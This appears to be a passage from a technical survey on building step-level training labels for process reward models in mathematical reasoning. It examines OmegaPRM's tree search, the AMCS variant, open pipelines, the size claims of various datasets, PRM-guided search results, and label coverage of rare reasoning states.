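Tree search can also help a model while it is answering a question. For this use in mathematics, Wei and colleagues list typical values of *c* between 1 and 4, at least eight times OmegaPRM's 0.125. These values may not suit OmegaPRM, because some of the other methods weight the bonus by how likely the model is to write a step, and they look for correct solutions instead of informative failures.

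### Set-up and problem filter

Luo and colleagues ran OmegaPRM on the 12,000 training problems of the MATH dataset. The policy was a version of Gemini Pro that they had fine-tuned on mathematical instructions, and it solved about 51% of the MATH test set. They allowed up to 100 searches per problem. With 16 pieces per solution and eight rollouts per test, a search on a complete solution takes about 32 rollouts. The maximum is therefore about 3,200 rollouts per problem, though searches that start deeper in the tree need fewer tests.

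Their screening drops problems that the policy solves in all or none of 32 attempts, which removes only extreme cases. A problem with a 5% success rate passes the screening 81% of the time, and one with a 1% success rate passes 28% of the time.

If such a hard problem has a success rate of 5%, eight new rollouts from the bare problem all fail 66% of the time. The search then starts with a root estimate of 0 and an empty pool. Keeping the 32 screening rollouts as the root's first entries avoids this and saves computation.

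### Which edges become training examples

An edge becomes a training example if it represents a single step. In the eight-step example, the search adds three edges to the tree:

| Edge | Steps covered | Estimate at the end of the edge | Training example? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem to step 4 | 4 | 0.25 | No |
| Step 4 to step 6 | 2 | 0.5 | No |
| Step 6 to step 7 | 1 | 0 | Yes, as a wrong step |

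Every completed search produces one single-step edge that ends in the error. If the last test passes, the search also produces a single-step edge for a correct step, as in the search that located 8′. If the last test passes half the time, 100 searches produce about 150 examples, with twice as many wrong steps as correct ones. Luo and colleagues describe their data as balanced but do not report the proportions. Their claim that the algorithm produces 75 times as many labels as exhaustive rollouts for the same computation depends on how they counted labels.

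The label should come from the node at the end of the edge. The notation in the formulas of both Luo and colleagues and *MM-PRM* (Du, Meng and colleagues, 2025), which applies OmegaPRM to mathematical problems with images, refers to the prefix before the step. Following it literally would give step 7 a label of 0.5 instead of 0. Luo and colleagues' worked example makes the intended meaning clear.

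They compared three ways to train a PRM on the tree. For the soft and hard labels, the PRM predicts a score *y* for each step and minimises the usual classification loss against the label *ŷ*:

$$-\sum_i \left[\hat{y}_i \log y_i + (1-\hat{y}_i)\log(1-y_i)\right]$$

Pairwise training instead compares two steps that follow the same prefix. A tree provides many such pairs, while a single solution contains only one next step for each prefix. If the two steps lead to success rates of *p* and *q*, imagine one rollout from each. The step whose rollout succeeds wins, and if both succeed or both fail, each step gets half a win. The target probability that the step with rate *p* wins is then

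$$p(1-q) + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[pq + (1-p)(1-q)\right] = \tfrac{1}{2}(1+p-q)$$

For rates of 0.5 and 0.25, the target is 0.625. If only one of the two steps has an estimate of zero, Luo and colleagues treat the other as clearly better.

On a small test set built from MATH test problems, the PRM trained on soft labels classified 70.1% of steps correctly, compared with 63.3% for hard labels and 64.2% for pairwise training. Luo and colleagues do not explain how they labelled the test steps. If they used rollouts, these accuracies partly measure how well the PRMs predict other rollout estimates.

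Du and colleagues also found that soft labels worked better. They used PRMs to choose among 16 solutions to each of 500 school problems, and soft labels led to higher accuracy with all six ways they tried of combining the step scores. The difference was large when they averaged the scores (43.0% against 34.4%) but negligible when they took the lowest score (37.4% against 36.8%).

Half of their training problems were multiple-choice, which may have contributed to the difference. If a question has four options and the model guesses at random in every rollout from a flawed prefix, there is a 90% chance that at least one of eight rollouts is right. The flawed step would then usually get a hard label of correct, while its soft label would average 0.25.

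Zhang and colleagues found that hard labels worked better than soft labels after a judging model had removed doubtful examples. Neither Luo and colleagues nor Du and colleagues used such a filter, so soft labels are the better-supported choice for unfiltered tree data.

### AMCS, an adaptive variant

Adaptive Monte Carlo Search (AMCS), a tree search by Ma and colleagues, gives uncertain prefixes more rollouts than clear ones and changes the selection score.

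To decide when to stop sampling, AMCS sorts the first six rollouts from a prefix into three groups by their length and the model's confidence in generating them. The groups are meant to separate different approaches to the problem. AMCS then calculates each group's uncertainty, which is half the width of a confidence interval around the group's success rate. It keeps sampling rollouts and assigning each to the group it most resembles until the combined uncertainty falls to 0.1, every group's uncertainty is low enough, or the total reaches 32 rollouts.

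The groups affect only the number of rollouts. AMCS calculates the final estimate by weighting each group's success rate by its number of rollouts:

$$\sum_j \frac{n_j}{n}\cdot\frac{s_j}{n_j} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j s_j$$

Here *s*ⱼ is the number of successes among the *n*ⱼ rollouts in group *j*, and *n* is the total number of rollouts. The group sizes cancel, which leaves the fraction of successful rollouts. A simpler rule without groups might therefore work equally well, but Ma and colleagues do not test one.

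Anyone who reimplements the method must also choose the confidence level. Ma and colleagues give 95% as an example, but at that level six failures in a row leave an uncertainty of about 0.19, so sampling would continue well past seven rollouts. A level of 68%, or one standard error on either side, fits their reported averages much better. Sampling then stops after six straight failures, or after slightly more than 20 rollouts if half succeed.

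For selection, AMCS uses nearly the same value *Q* as OmegaPRM but gradually reduces the weight of the bonus. In search number *t*, the score is

$$(1-w_t)\,Q + w_t\,U, \qquad w_t = e^{-t/T}$$

The bonus has all the weight at the start, 37% of it when *t* = *T* and 5% when *t* = 3*T*. With these weights and the *Q* and *U* values from the earlier example, the unvisited prefix would score higher than the bare problem until *t* reached about 0.72*T*, and lower after that. AMCS therefore guarantees the shift from exploration to exploitation that OmegaPRM's growing bonus can delay. Its bonus also grows more slowly because it depends on the logarithm of the visit count.

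Ma and colleagues exaggerate the saving in rollouts. They compare AMCS with a fixed 16 rollouts per node and cite OmegaPRM as an example, but OmegaPRM uses eight. AMCS averages about seven rollouts on the clearest nodes and 20 on the most uncertain, so it probably uses more per node than OmegaPRM. The extra rollouts on uncertain nodes make those estimates more precise.

A more serious problem with their evaluation is that the PRM apparently trained on problems from its own test. They write that they generated the training data from problems in MATH500 and GSM8K, and they also test on both. MATH500 is a set of 500 problems that Lightman and colleagues held out for testing. They may have meant the MATH training set, but if the description is correct, the overlap makes the headline MATH500 accuracy of 76.2% unreliable.

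The other tests give mixed support. Ma and colleagues used their PRM and one trained on human labels to guide the same models. With Llama-3.2-3B and beam search, which keeps the best few partial solutions at each step, their PRM scored 8.9 percentage points higher than the other on MATH500. It led by only 1.6 points on Omni-MATH, where no overlap is apparent, and trailed by 0.3 on OlympiadBench. These results would fit an unfair advantage from the overlap, but with GLM-4-9B the gap was larger on Omni-MATH, where their PRM led by 6.9 points, than on MATH500, where it led by 0.6.

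In another experiment, they trained a model further with PRMs as the reward and tested it on a Hungarian mathematics exam. The model trained with their PRM scored 53.1%, compared with 46.9% for the best alternatives. All the reported percentages are multiples of 1/32, so the difference is probably two questions.

None of these experiments compares AMCS with OmegaPRM on the same problems and base model, so they do not show whether adaptive rollouts or the changing weight improve the data.

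### Open implementations and their settings

Developers can start from existing code. Du and colleagues published their full pipeline, which produced about 747,000 step labels from 10,000 school problems with images. *OpenR* (Jun Wang, Meng Fang and colleagues, 2024), an open framework for training and running reasoning models, includes a simpler version for text problems. It also offers MATH-APS, a version of the MATH dataset already processed with OmegaPRM, so developers can use the labels without running the search.

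Both pipelines start from a file of problems with known final answers. The user must also choose a model to write the rollouts and a way to check their answers. The code repository for ModalMinds' *MM-PRM* suggests using a language model such as Qwen2.5 to judge whether a final answer is correct, since the same answer can take several forms. Checking a sample of these judgements is worthwhile, because under hard labels a single wrongly accepted answer marks a failed prefix as recoverable.

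The OpenR script attempts each problem 20 times and skips the problem if the answers are all correct or all wrong. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, the script skips the problem 36% of the time, compared with 19% for the 32 attempts that Luo and colleagues make.

How the script calculates its estimates is also worth checking. OpenR's documentation shows a function that supposedly uses binary search but does not look for an error. It draws five random subsets of the stored rollouts and averages their success rates. On average, the result equals the success rate over all the stored rollouts, so the sampling adds noise but no information. The subsets can also all miss a lone success, which turns a positive hard label into a negative one. Using the success rate over all the stored rollouts is simpler and more accurate.

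The main settings and their published values are:

| Setting | Published value | Effect of changing it |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts per estimate | 8 (OmegaPRM) | More rollouts find rarer successes but cost more |
| *α* | 0.5 (OmegaPRM) | A lower value strengthens the preference for high-estimate nodes |
| *L* | 500 tokens (OmegaPRM) | A higher value weakens the penalty on long rollouts |
| *c* | 0.125 (both) | A higher value favours rarely visited nodes |
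| Limit per problem | 100 searches (OmegaPRM); 200 searches or 1,000 rollouts (MM-PRM) | A higher limit allows a larger tree |
| Sampling temperature | 1.0 (MM-PRM) | A higher value makes rollouts more varied |

The length setting, *L*, needs the most attention with current reasoning models. For a rollout of 10,000 tokens, *L* = 500 multiplies the value by 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12. Raising a node's estimate from 1/8 to 7/8 then adds only about 0.05 to the score, so the estimates have little effect on the algorithm's choices. Setting *L* to the typical rollout length restores their influence.

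If MM-PRM uses eight rollouts per estimate and two estimates per search, a problem reaches the limit of 1,000 rollouts after about 62 searches, so the limit of 200 searches has no effect. A developer who wants larger trees would need to raise the rollout limit first.

Finally, the user has to turn the finished tree into training data. Luo and colleagues use each edge as a separate example, while ModalMinds provides a script that samples complete paths from the tree and labels each step. Paths that share a prefix repeat its labels, so a problem with many branches can contribute the same early steps many times. Removing the duplicates or limiting the paths per problem prevents those steps from dominating the training data.

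## How much search enlarges the labelled data

Luo and colleagues compared OmegaPRM with exhaustive labelling using the same amount of computation. They report 200,000 data points from the exhaustive method and 15 million from OmegaPRM, a ratio of 75 to 1, and they drew 1.5 million of the 15 million at random for training. If the ratio applied to the labels a PRM learns from, tree search would reduce the computation needed per label by almost 99%. Binary search accounts for only a small part of the 75-fold difference.

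### The arithmetic behind 75 to 1

Measuring a prefix directly takes *k* rollouts under either method, so search can't reduce the number of rollouts per measured label. Binary search does reduce the number of measurements per solution, by a factor of four when a solution has 16 pieces. The remaining factor of about 19 must come from reused rollouts, inferred labels or the way Luo and colleagues counted. They don't define a data point, explain how they measured the budget or break down either total in the main text or appendix.

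Suppose each of the 200,000 exhaustive points is one step tested with eight rollouts. The budget is then 200,000 tests, and OmegaPRM would need 75 points from every test. On the earlier assumptions about rollout length, this is what one test yields on average when the search covers a complete 16-piece solution:

| What counts as a data point | Exhaustive | Binary search |
|---|---|---|
| Measured prefixes | 1 | 1 |
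| All labelled steps of the tested solution | 1 | 4 |
| All pieces of text in the rollouts | 60 | 64 |

No row gives a ratio near 75. A comparison across rows would, with 64 pieces of text for OmegaPRM against one measured prefix for the exhaustive method. The ratio could also come from comparing step labels with solutions. Math-Shepherd's published size is a number of solutions, and if the 200,000 are solutions of 16 steps each, the exhaustive run made 3.2 million tests. Fifteen million step labels would then be 4.7 per test, close to the factor of four. Both explanations are guesses, and the published figures don't show which, if either, is correct.

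Reusing rollouts does little to increase the number of step labels. A search on a stored rollout with four new pieces labels four steps in two tests, which is half as many labels per test as a search on a complete solution. Reuse helps more with locating errors, because the same search finds one error in two tests instead of four. If a wrong rollout adds only one piece to a recoverable prefix, that piece must be the error, and no test is needed.

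Luo and colleagues allowed 100 searches on each of at most 12,000 problems, so they could locate at most 1.2 million errors. At about four tests per search, they would have measured at most about 4.8 million prefixes. If the same limit applied to the efficiency comparison, at least two thirds of the 15 million points were not direct measurements.

The smaller figure, 1.5 million labels, is easier to explain. Luo and colleagues describe it as the result of limiting the experiments to 100 searches, and they mention no larger set in that description. The searches would produce about that many labels if each edge covering a single step counted once. At roughly 150 such edges per problem, 12,000 problems would give 1.8 million labels, and the screening removed some of the problems.

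*MM-PRM* describes an independent run of OmegaPRM that produced about 747,000 step labels from 10,000 problems, or 75 per problem. This allows a rough check on whether OmegaPRM is 75 times as efficient as exhaustive labelling. If it were, those 75 labels would have taken as much computation as one exhaustive label, which is a single test per problem. One test can't label 75 steps of a school problem, so this run's efficiency must have been far below 75 to 1, though the published totals don't allow an exact figure.

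### Four counts for one tree

Four separate counts make a dataset's size easier to interpret. *Measured prefixes* are those with their own rollouts. *Inferred step labels* follow from a step's position relative to a tested prefix or a known final answer. *Located errors* are the steps at which a recoverable prefix becomes unrecoverable. *Distinct problems* are the questions the labels come from.

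In the eight-step example, the tree's two searches used 32 rollouts to test four prefixes and located errors at steps 7 and 8′. With exhaustive testing, the same 32 rollouts would cover only four steps, or half of one solution.

| Count | Tree | Exhaustive labelling |
|---|---|---|
| Measured prefixes | 4 | 4 |
| Inferred step labels | 6 | 0 |
| Located errors | 2 | Half of one, on average |
| Distinct problems | 1 | Half of one |

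The six inferred labels belong to steps 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and 8′. Only three of the ten labelled steps become training examples under Luo and colleagues' rule, because only the edges ending at steps 7, 7′ and 8′ cover a single step. A developer could truthfully report the size of this tree as ten, four, three, two or one.

The differences grow with the tree. Suppose 100 searches on one problem each take two tests and label four new steps. Together they use 1,600 rollouts and produce 200 measured prefixes, 200 inferred labels and 100 located errors. Exhaustive labelling with 1,600 rollouts covers 200 steps, or between 12 and 13 complete solutions with one error each. The tree has the same number of measured prefixes, twice as many labels and eight times as many located errors. But the exhaustively labelled solutions could come from 12 different problems, while the tree covers only one.

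The number of located errors is the most informative of the four measures for training a PRM to locate errors, provided the number of distinct problems is reported with it. The total number of step labels is the least informative, because a developer can raise it by splitting the same solutions into shorter steps.

### Why labels with a shared prefix add less

Jia and colleagues describe the prefixes of one solution as highly dependent and redundant, because the position of the first error determines the label of every prefix.

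The redundancy explains why binary search can label so many steps with so few tests. If the first error is equally likely to be in any of 16 pieces, its position carries log₂ 16 = 4 bits of information. Four yes-or-no tests provide at most 4 bits, so the search gets all the information about the position from its tests, and the 12 inferred labels add none. Those labels can still help with training, because each comes with different text and a PRM has to learn to accept ordinary correct steps.

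Searches on the same problem also overlap. They share the question, often the opening steps, and sometimes the same mistake in different words. Survey statisticians have a formula for a similar situation, in which interviewers question several people from each household. If *n* labels come in groups of *m*, and any two labels in a group have a correlation of *ρ*, the labels are worth about as much as this number of independent ones:

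$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Suppose there are 12,000 problems and the correlation between labels on the same problem is 0.1, a value chosen for illustration. With 125 labels per problem, there are 1.5 million labels, equivalent to about 112,000 independent ones. With 1,250 per problem, there are 15 million, equivalent to about 119,000. Ten times as many labels on the same problems therefore increase the effective number by about 6%, while twice as many problems with the same number of labels each would double it.

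The formula is exact for estimating an average, but a neural network may learn at a different rate. Some overlap is also useful, because two continuations of the same prefix, one that can still succeed and one that can't, isolate the step that made the difference. Still, the calculation suggests why Luo and colleagues may have lost little by discarding nine tenths of the data. They don't report a PRM trained on all 15 million points, so the effect is unknown.

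### Labels and problems in later datasets

Dividing each dataset's labels by its problems shows how differently developers spend their effort:

| Dataset | Step labels | Problems | Labels per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmegaPRM, as generated | 15 million | 12,000 | 1,250 |
| OmegaPRM, as used | 1.5 million | 12,000 | 125 |
| MM-PRM | 747,000 | 10,000 | 75 |
| PRM800K (human labels) | 800,000 | 12,000 | 67 |
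| Epic50k | 50,000 | 3,500 | 14 |

The OmegaPRM rows use the number of problems before screening, so the true ratios are somewhat higher. The project page for *MM-PRM* reports over 1 million labels from about 10,000 problems. The paper reports a quarter fewer labels, and the page doesn't explain the difference. DualMath-1.1M, the dataset accompanying *Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* (2025), is a similar size, judging by its name.

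Sun and colleagues built the Epic50k dataset with their adaptive binary search, putting more effort into choosing solutions than into multiplying labels. Three language models wrote the solutions, and the selection favoured harder problems. For each problem, Sun and colleagues kept two correct and six wrong solutions that were as unlike one another as possible. At about ten steps each, 28,000 solutions would contain roughly 280,000 steps. Epic50k has fewer than a fifth as many, split about evenly between correct and incorrect steps, and Sun and colleagues don't explain how they chose them. Building the dataset took four A100 graphics processors about 260 hours.

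### What the larger OmegaPRM dataset bought

Luo and colleagues tested their PRM in 2024 by *weighted majority voting*. A model writes 64 solutions to a problem, and each solution votes for its own answer with a weight equal to its PRM score, here the product of its step scores. In plain majority voting, every solution has the same weight. They used their fine-tuned Gemini Pro and the open model Gemma 2 27B to write the solutions. The table gives the percentage of problems solved by plain voting and with weights from PRMs trained on four datasets:

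| Model and test set | Plain voting | OmegaPRM | PRM800K | Math-Shepherd | Luo and colleagues' exhaustive labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro, MATH500 | 67.2 | 69.4 | 67.6 | 67.2 | 67.2 |
| Gemma 2, MATH500 | 54.7 | 58.2 | 57.2 | 57.4 | 55.2 |
| Gemini Pro, GSM8K | 92.7 | 93.6 | 92.9 | 92.7 | 91.8 |
| Gemma 2, GSM8K | 90.6 | 92.2 | 91.7 | 90.5 | 91.4 |

OmegaPRM's data gave the best result in every row, but the margins are small. The abstract reports a rise from 51% to 69.4% on competition problems. Plain voting reaches 67.2% without the PRM, so the PRM adds 2.2 of the 18.4 percentage points, or 11 problems out of 500. With Gemma 2, the PRM trained on OmegaPRM's data leads the one trained on Math-Shepherd by 0.8 points, or four problems.

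The fairest comparison is with the exhaustive labels that Luo and colleagues produced, since the same policy wrote those solutions. Training on OmegaPRM's labels instead gained 2.2 points with Gemini Pro and 3.0 with Gemma 2. OmegaPRM's training set was also seven and a half times as large, if the exhaustive dataset is the one with 200,000 data points. The gain may come from the volume of labels, from favouring mistakes the policy should have avoided, or from both. Training a PRM on a random 200,000 of the OmegaPRM labels would have separated the two explanations, but Luo and colleagues don't report such a test.

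Gains for the later datasets with images look larger, partly because of the baseline. When *MM-PRM* chose among 16 solutions, accuracy on its own test set of school problems was 42.8%, compared with 33.9% for an answer drawn at random from the 16. A random draw is a much easier baseline than majority voting. *Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* compares its PRM with majority voting. At the largest number of samples, the PRM scored 55.0 against 50.7 on MathVerse and 35.1 against 33.1 on MathVision, two test sets of problems with images. These gains show that the PRM is useful, but they don't show how much of its data it needed.

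### A smaller dataset that did better

The clearest evidence against judging a dataset by its volume comes from Sun and colleagues. They trained the same base model, a Qwen model for mathematics with 1.5 billion parameters, on three datasets and measured how well each PRM located first errors in ProcessBench. The F1 scores were:

| Training data | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
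|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 48.9 | 34.1 | 9.8 | 13.7 | 26.6 |
| Epic50k | 55.6 | 36.1 | 20.2 | 30.0 | 35.5 |
| PRM800K | 34.0 | 55.3 | 34.2 | 41.0 | 41.1 |

Epic50k outperformed Math-Shepherd on every part of the test with less than a tenth as much data. The gap was widest on the two Olympiad-level sets, although Epic50k contains no problems of that kind. Epic50k did better even on grade-school problems, which make up a large share of Math-Shepherd but don't appear in Epic50k.

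Sun and colleagues conclude that quality matters more than quantity. But Epic50k differs from Math-Shepherd in several ways, with a stricter threshold for correct steps, solutions from newer models, harder problems and a balanced mix of labels. Testing label quality alone would mean relabelling Math-Shepherd's solutions with Sun and colleagues' method and training on the result.

Their experiment with different amounts of data better shows the effect of volume. They trained PRMs on random subsets of PRM800K and Math-Shepherd, starting at 50,000 labels, and used each to choose among 128 solutions to each problem in MATH500. The PRMs trained on Math-Shepherd scored below the one trained on Epic50k at every size, so adding data did not make up for Math-Shepherd's other weaknesses. The PRMs trained on PRM800K's human labels outperformed the Epic50k one only beyond 500,000 labels, ten times as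 many as Epic50k has.

Whether Epic50k or PRM800K does better depends on the task. When the PRMs chose among 128 solutions, Epic50k scored higher on solutions from two of three models (38.0% against 35.8%, and 57.2% against 56.2%) and slightly lower on those from the third (61.8% against 62.2%). PRM800K's human labels gave much better results on average for locating errors. This pattern is expected, because rollout labels measure the chance of success, even with a stricter threshold. Sun and colleagues believe that a larger dataset made by their method would surpass PRM800K, but they lacked the computing budget to try.

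These results suggest that a developer with a fixed number of rollouts would gain more from using them on more problems and more varied solutions than on deeper trees. A tree is the better choice when problems with known answers are scarce. A developer could test whether 100 searches per problem are too many by training one PRM on the first 20 searches from each tree and another on all of them, then comparing their scores on ProcessBench.

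### Guiding a search with the trained PRM

A PRM can also guide a search while a model is answering a question. It scores partial solutions rather than finished ones, and the search extends those with the highest scores. This use depends on accurate scores for early steps, so it should benefit most from detailed step labels.

Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, tested the idea on 23 sets of mathematical problems. They used a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and the PRM that Zhang and colleagues had released for it, the one trained on consensus-filtered labels. The baseline was *best-of-N*, in which the model writes *N* complete solutions and the PRM picks one. The mean accuracies were:

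| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Best of 8, by the score of the last step | 72.7 |
| Beam search | 71.9 |
| Greedy search, 6 candidates per step | 71.6 |
| Majority vote among 8 | 71.4 |
| Greedy search, 20 candidates per step | 71.2 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2 |
| Greedy best-first search | 46.0 |
| At least one of 8 solutions correct | 79.8 |

No tree search beat best-of-8. Greedy best-first search scored far lower, while the other tree searches in the table came within two points of best-of-8. The tree searches also generated considerably more text. The last row shows that a perfect selector could have scored seven points higher than the PRM with the same eight solutions, so the PRM's selection limited the score more than the supply of correct solutions did.

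Cinquin and colleagues also designed a search that decides how many candidates to sample for each next step. It treats sampling as a purchase. Every new candidate costs *c*, and the search stops when the best PRM score so far reaches a threshold *m*\* that satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max(0,\, f - m^*)\right] = c$$

Here *f* is the score of the next candidate. At the threshold, the expected improvement from one more sample equals the penalty for drawing it. The rule is optimal if the aim is a high PRM score and the distribution of scores is known. In practice, the search has to estimate that distribution. The method solved 70.5% or 71.4% of problems, depending on how the penalty changed during the search, significantly fewer than best-of-8. Greedy search did no better with 20 candidates than with six. One likely reason is that the highest of many imperfect scores often belongs to a step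 the PRM overrates.

Cinquin and colleagues blame the PRM's poor scoring of early steps. The correlation between the PRM's score and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and 0.37 ten steps earlier. Part of this gap is unavoidable, because even a perfect estimate of the success rate would predict the outcome less well early in a solution, when more can still go right or wrong. The correlation was also lower on problems unlike those in the PRM's training data, which suggests that labels on new kinds of problem would help more than extra labels on the same problems.

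The study covers one model and one PRM, and it tests search as a way of answering questions, so it doesn't show that tree search is a poor way to collect labels. But it weakens one argument for collecting many labels, because a PRM trained on carefully filtered step labels was most useful when it scored complete solutions.

### Training on final answers alone

Some methods need no rollouts. *LeanPRM* gets its step labels from a proof checker. Jia and colleagues trained a PRM without step labels. They took Math-Shepherd's solutions, discarded the rollout labels, which had required tens of millions of rollouts, and kept only the record of whether each final answer was correct.

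Learnable Credit Assignment (LCA) treats a solution as wrong if at least one of its prefixes is erroneous. The process reward model (PRM) gives each prefix *t* a probability *p*ₜ of being erroneous, and a formula combines these into one probability that the whole solution is wrong. Training compares that probability with whether the final answer is correct.

Taking the highest *p*ₜ would follow the principle most directly, but it failed in their preliminary experiments. The last prefix contains the complete solution, so the PRM can do well by judging that prefix and ignoring the others. It then becomes a model that scores only final answers. Jia and colleagues instead use a weighted sum that gives more weight to higher probabilities:

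$$\hat{p} = \sum_t w_t\, p_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{p_t/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{p_j/\alpha}}$$

The constant *α* controls how unequal the weights are. Suppose the PRM assigns the five prefixes of the baker's solution the probabilities 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9. With *α* = 0.2, the combined probability is 0.89, close to the maximum of 0.9, while a plain average would give 0.58. All five prefixes still have some weight, so training adjusts the probability of each one.

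The PRM learns to locate errors by training on many correct and wrong solutions. Each correct solution lowers the error probabilities of all its prefixes. Because sound openings occur in both kinds of solution, the PRM learns to accept them and to attribute the errors in wrong solutions to later steps. Jia and colleagues prove that, for a small enough *α*, the loss is lowest when the PRM labels every prefix correctly, except those that almost never occur. In their experiments, LCA outperformed earlier PRMs trained from final answers, a group in which they include PRMs trained on rollout labels.

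The proof requires that sound prefixes not occur too much more often in wrong solutions than in correct ones, a condition that matters on hard problems. If the policy solves a problem 2% of the time, a sound prefix shared by all its solutions occurs 49 times as often in wrong solutions as in correct ones. If the policy never solves the problem, the ratio is infinite and the condition fails. Rollouts have the same weakness, because every test on such a problem fails.

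LCA also treats every solution with a correct answer as free of errors. Experts who labelled solutions for Zheng and colleagues found a wrong step in about half of those that reached the correct answer on the harder Olympiad-level set. On such data, LCA would learn to accept many of the mistakes it is supposed to find.

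## Does search reach rare reasoning states?

Tree search might still justify its extra compute if it labelled mistakes that independent solutions seldom contain. Independent sampling mostly returns the policy's usual solutions, so a PRM trained on them may get no examples of unusual mistakes. Tree search can sample many times from one prefix, which makes some unlikely continuations much easier to find. How much this helps depends on what "rare" means and on which prefixes it samples from.

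### Three meanings of "rare"

A reasoning state can be *improbable* under the policy. Suppose one in 1,000 solutions to the baker's problem subtracts the 8 burnt rolls from every tray, which gives 20 rolls, and therefore five bags and 15 euros. A developer who samples 100 solutions has about a 10% chance of seeing this mistake.

A state can also be *unlabelled*, however often the policy reaches it. Rounding 52 ÷ 4 down to 12 may be a common mistake, but a dataset without packing problems would contain no example of it. Adding such problems would fix this without tree search.

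Finally, a state can involve a *different kind of reasoning*. Most solutions to the baker's problem count the rolls and then the bags. A solution could instead use the price of four rolls, 3 euros, to get 75 cents per roll, then multiply by 52 to get 39 euros. Rewording "52 rolls fill 12 bags" as "12 bags hold the 52 rolls" changes the text but not the reasoning.

The probability of a prefix's exact wording is a poor measure of any of these. If the policy assigns a probability of 0.8 to every token of a 100-token prefix, the prefix has a probability of about 2 in 10 billion. Nearly every prefix in a tree is therefore improbable as text, even if the tree contains only one or two ways of solving the problem. A useful measure of coverage must group different wordings of the same state together.

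### Every node is text that the policy wrote

OmegaPRM creates nodes by cutting rollouts, all of which the policy generates. The search can therefore change how often a state appears in the data, but it cannot add a state that the policy can't produce. Wei and colleagues describe search at test time similarly, as a way to apply computation to a fixed model.

In principle, search can reach almost any reasoning state, because a language model gives every possible token some probability. In practice, the computing budget limits which states it finds. A mistake that occurs once in a million solutions has a 0.3% chance of appearing among 3,200 independent solutions, and OmegaPRM runs at most about that many rollouts per problem.

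The sampling method can also make some states unreachable. *Nucleus sampling*, a common method, keeps only the most likely next tokens, up to a total probability of, say, 95%. If more likely tokens fill that share, the sampler never picks a token with 1% probability, however many rollouts it draws.

Within these limits, the starting point matters a great deal. For any state that continues a given prefix,

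$$P(\text{state} \mid \text{prefix}) = \frac{P(\text{state})}{P(\text{prefix})}$$

Starting from a prefix that appears in half of all solutions only doubles the chance of reaching the state, compared with a 100-fold increase for a prefix that appears in 1% of them.

### A state that needs two unlikely moves

Suppose a state requires two moves in a row, and the policy makes each 1% of the time. An independent solution then reaches the state with probability 1 in 10,000. The table compares four ways to use 800 samples. In the last three, the first 400 samples stop after the first move, so these plans generate less text than 800 full solutions.

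| Samples | Chance of reaching the state |
|---|---|
| 800 from the start | 7.7% |
| 400 from the start, then 400 from the right prefix | 96% |
| 400 from the start, then 20 from each of 20 prefixes, one of which is right | 18% |
| 400 from the start, then one continuation of each | 4% |

The second plan works because the first 400 samples have a 98% chance of including the first move, and the next 400 have the same chance of including the second. But the plan requires knowing which prefix to continue. If the search divides its samples among 20 candidates, it loses most of the advantage, and if it continues every sample once, it does no better than sampling 400 full solutions independently.

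Engineers use the same idea, called *multilevel splitting*, to simulate rare failures. To estimate how often a network queue overflows, they might define a half-full queue as an intermediate level and make several copies of each simulation that reaches it. They then multiply the fractions that pass each level. If 1% of the simulations reach half full and 1% of the copies go on to overflow, the overall probability is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001. The method works well for queues because a fuller queue is closer to overflowing.

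Reasoning has no equally reliable scale. A rising success rate is a sign of progress towards a correct solution, but the success rate gives little guidance in a search for an unusual mistake, because a prefix one move away from that mistake may look like any other sound prefix. A developer could direct the search towards unfamiliar text, but would need a measure of unfamiliarity that ignores differences in wording.

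Splitting also distorts frequencies. In the example, about 1% of the continuations from the chosen prefix contain the second move, although only 0.01% of ordinary solutions reach the state. This does not make the labels wrong, but a developer estimating how often the policy makes a mistake must correct for where the search started.

### How OmegaPRM spreads its rollouts

OmegaPRM's selection rule gives higher scores to wrong rollouts from prefixes where the policy usually succeeds, and adds a bonus for rarely visited nodes. The score does not depend on how likely the policy was to write the text, so the rule does not target improbable states.

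Favoring prefixes that usually succeed does find some less common mistakes. If seven of eight rollouts from a prefix are correct, the eighth contains a mistake that the policy avoids most of the time. But eight rollouts will usually miss much rarer mistakes. A mistake the policy makes 1% of the time from a given prefix has a 7.7% chance of appearing among them, and one it makes 0.1% of the time has a 0.8% chance.

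Luo and colleagues do not describe a step where the algorithm returns to a tested prefix to draw more rollouts. With 3,200 rollouts, OmegaPRM can draw eight from each of about 400 prefixes, whereas the successful plan in the example used 400 samples from a single prefix.

This limits what the tree can reach. Suppose the first of the two unlikely moves is possible only at the start of a solution. Even if the algorithm keeps all 32 screening rollouts, the chance that at least one includes that move is 27.5%, and later choices cannot raise the chance of reaching the state above that. Sampling 3,200 independent solutions reaches the state 27.4% of the time. The best possible tree would therefore match plain sampling, while generating less text because rollouts from later prefixes are shorter. A tree that tested only one prefix between the two moves would succeed about 2% of the time.

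Tree search does better when an unlikely move can occur at many points, because each tested prefix gives eight new chances to see it. If the algorithm could draw more rollouts from selected prefixes, it would no longer be limited to eight, but the developer would still have to decide which prefixes to sample further.

### What the problem filter removes

OmegaPRM's screening with 32 attempts also affects coverage, because it removes very easy problems as often as very hard ones:

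| Policy's success rate on the problem | Chance that the problem passes |
|---|---|
| 0.1% or 99.9% | 3% |
| 1% or 99% | 27.5% |
| 5% or 95% | 81% |
| 10% or 90% | 97% |

The filter discards very hard problems, and with them the mistakes that occur only on such problems. It also discards very easy problems before the search begins, including almost three quarters of those the policy solves 99% of the time. A wrong solution to one of these is a clear example of a mistake the policy should have avoided, which is what the selection rule is meant to find.

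Luo and colleagues filter at both ends to reduce false verdicts in the rollout tests, so cleaner labels come at the expense of coverage.

*DeepSearch* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) uses tree search to train a policy and chooses problems quite differently. The policy attempts each problem four times, and the problem is typically kept for the next round only if all four attempts fail (a success rate below 25%). A problem that the policy solves 1% of the time has a 96% chance of being kept, and one that it solves half the time has a 6% chance.

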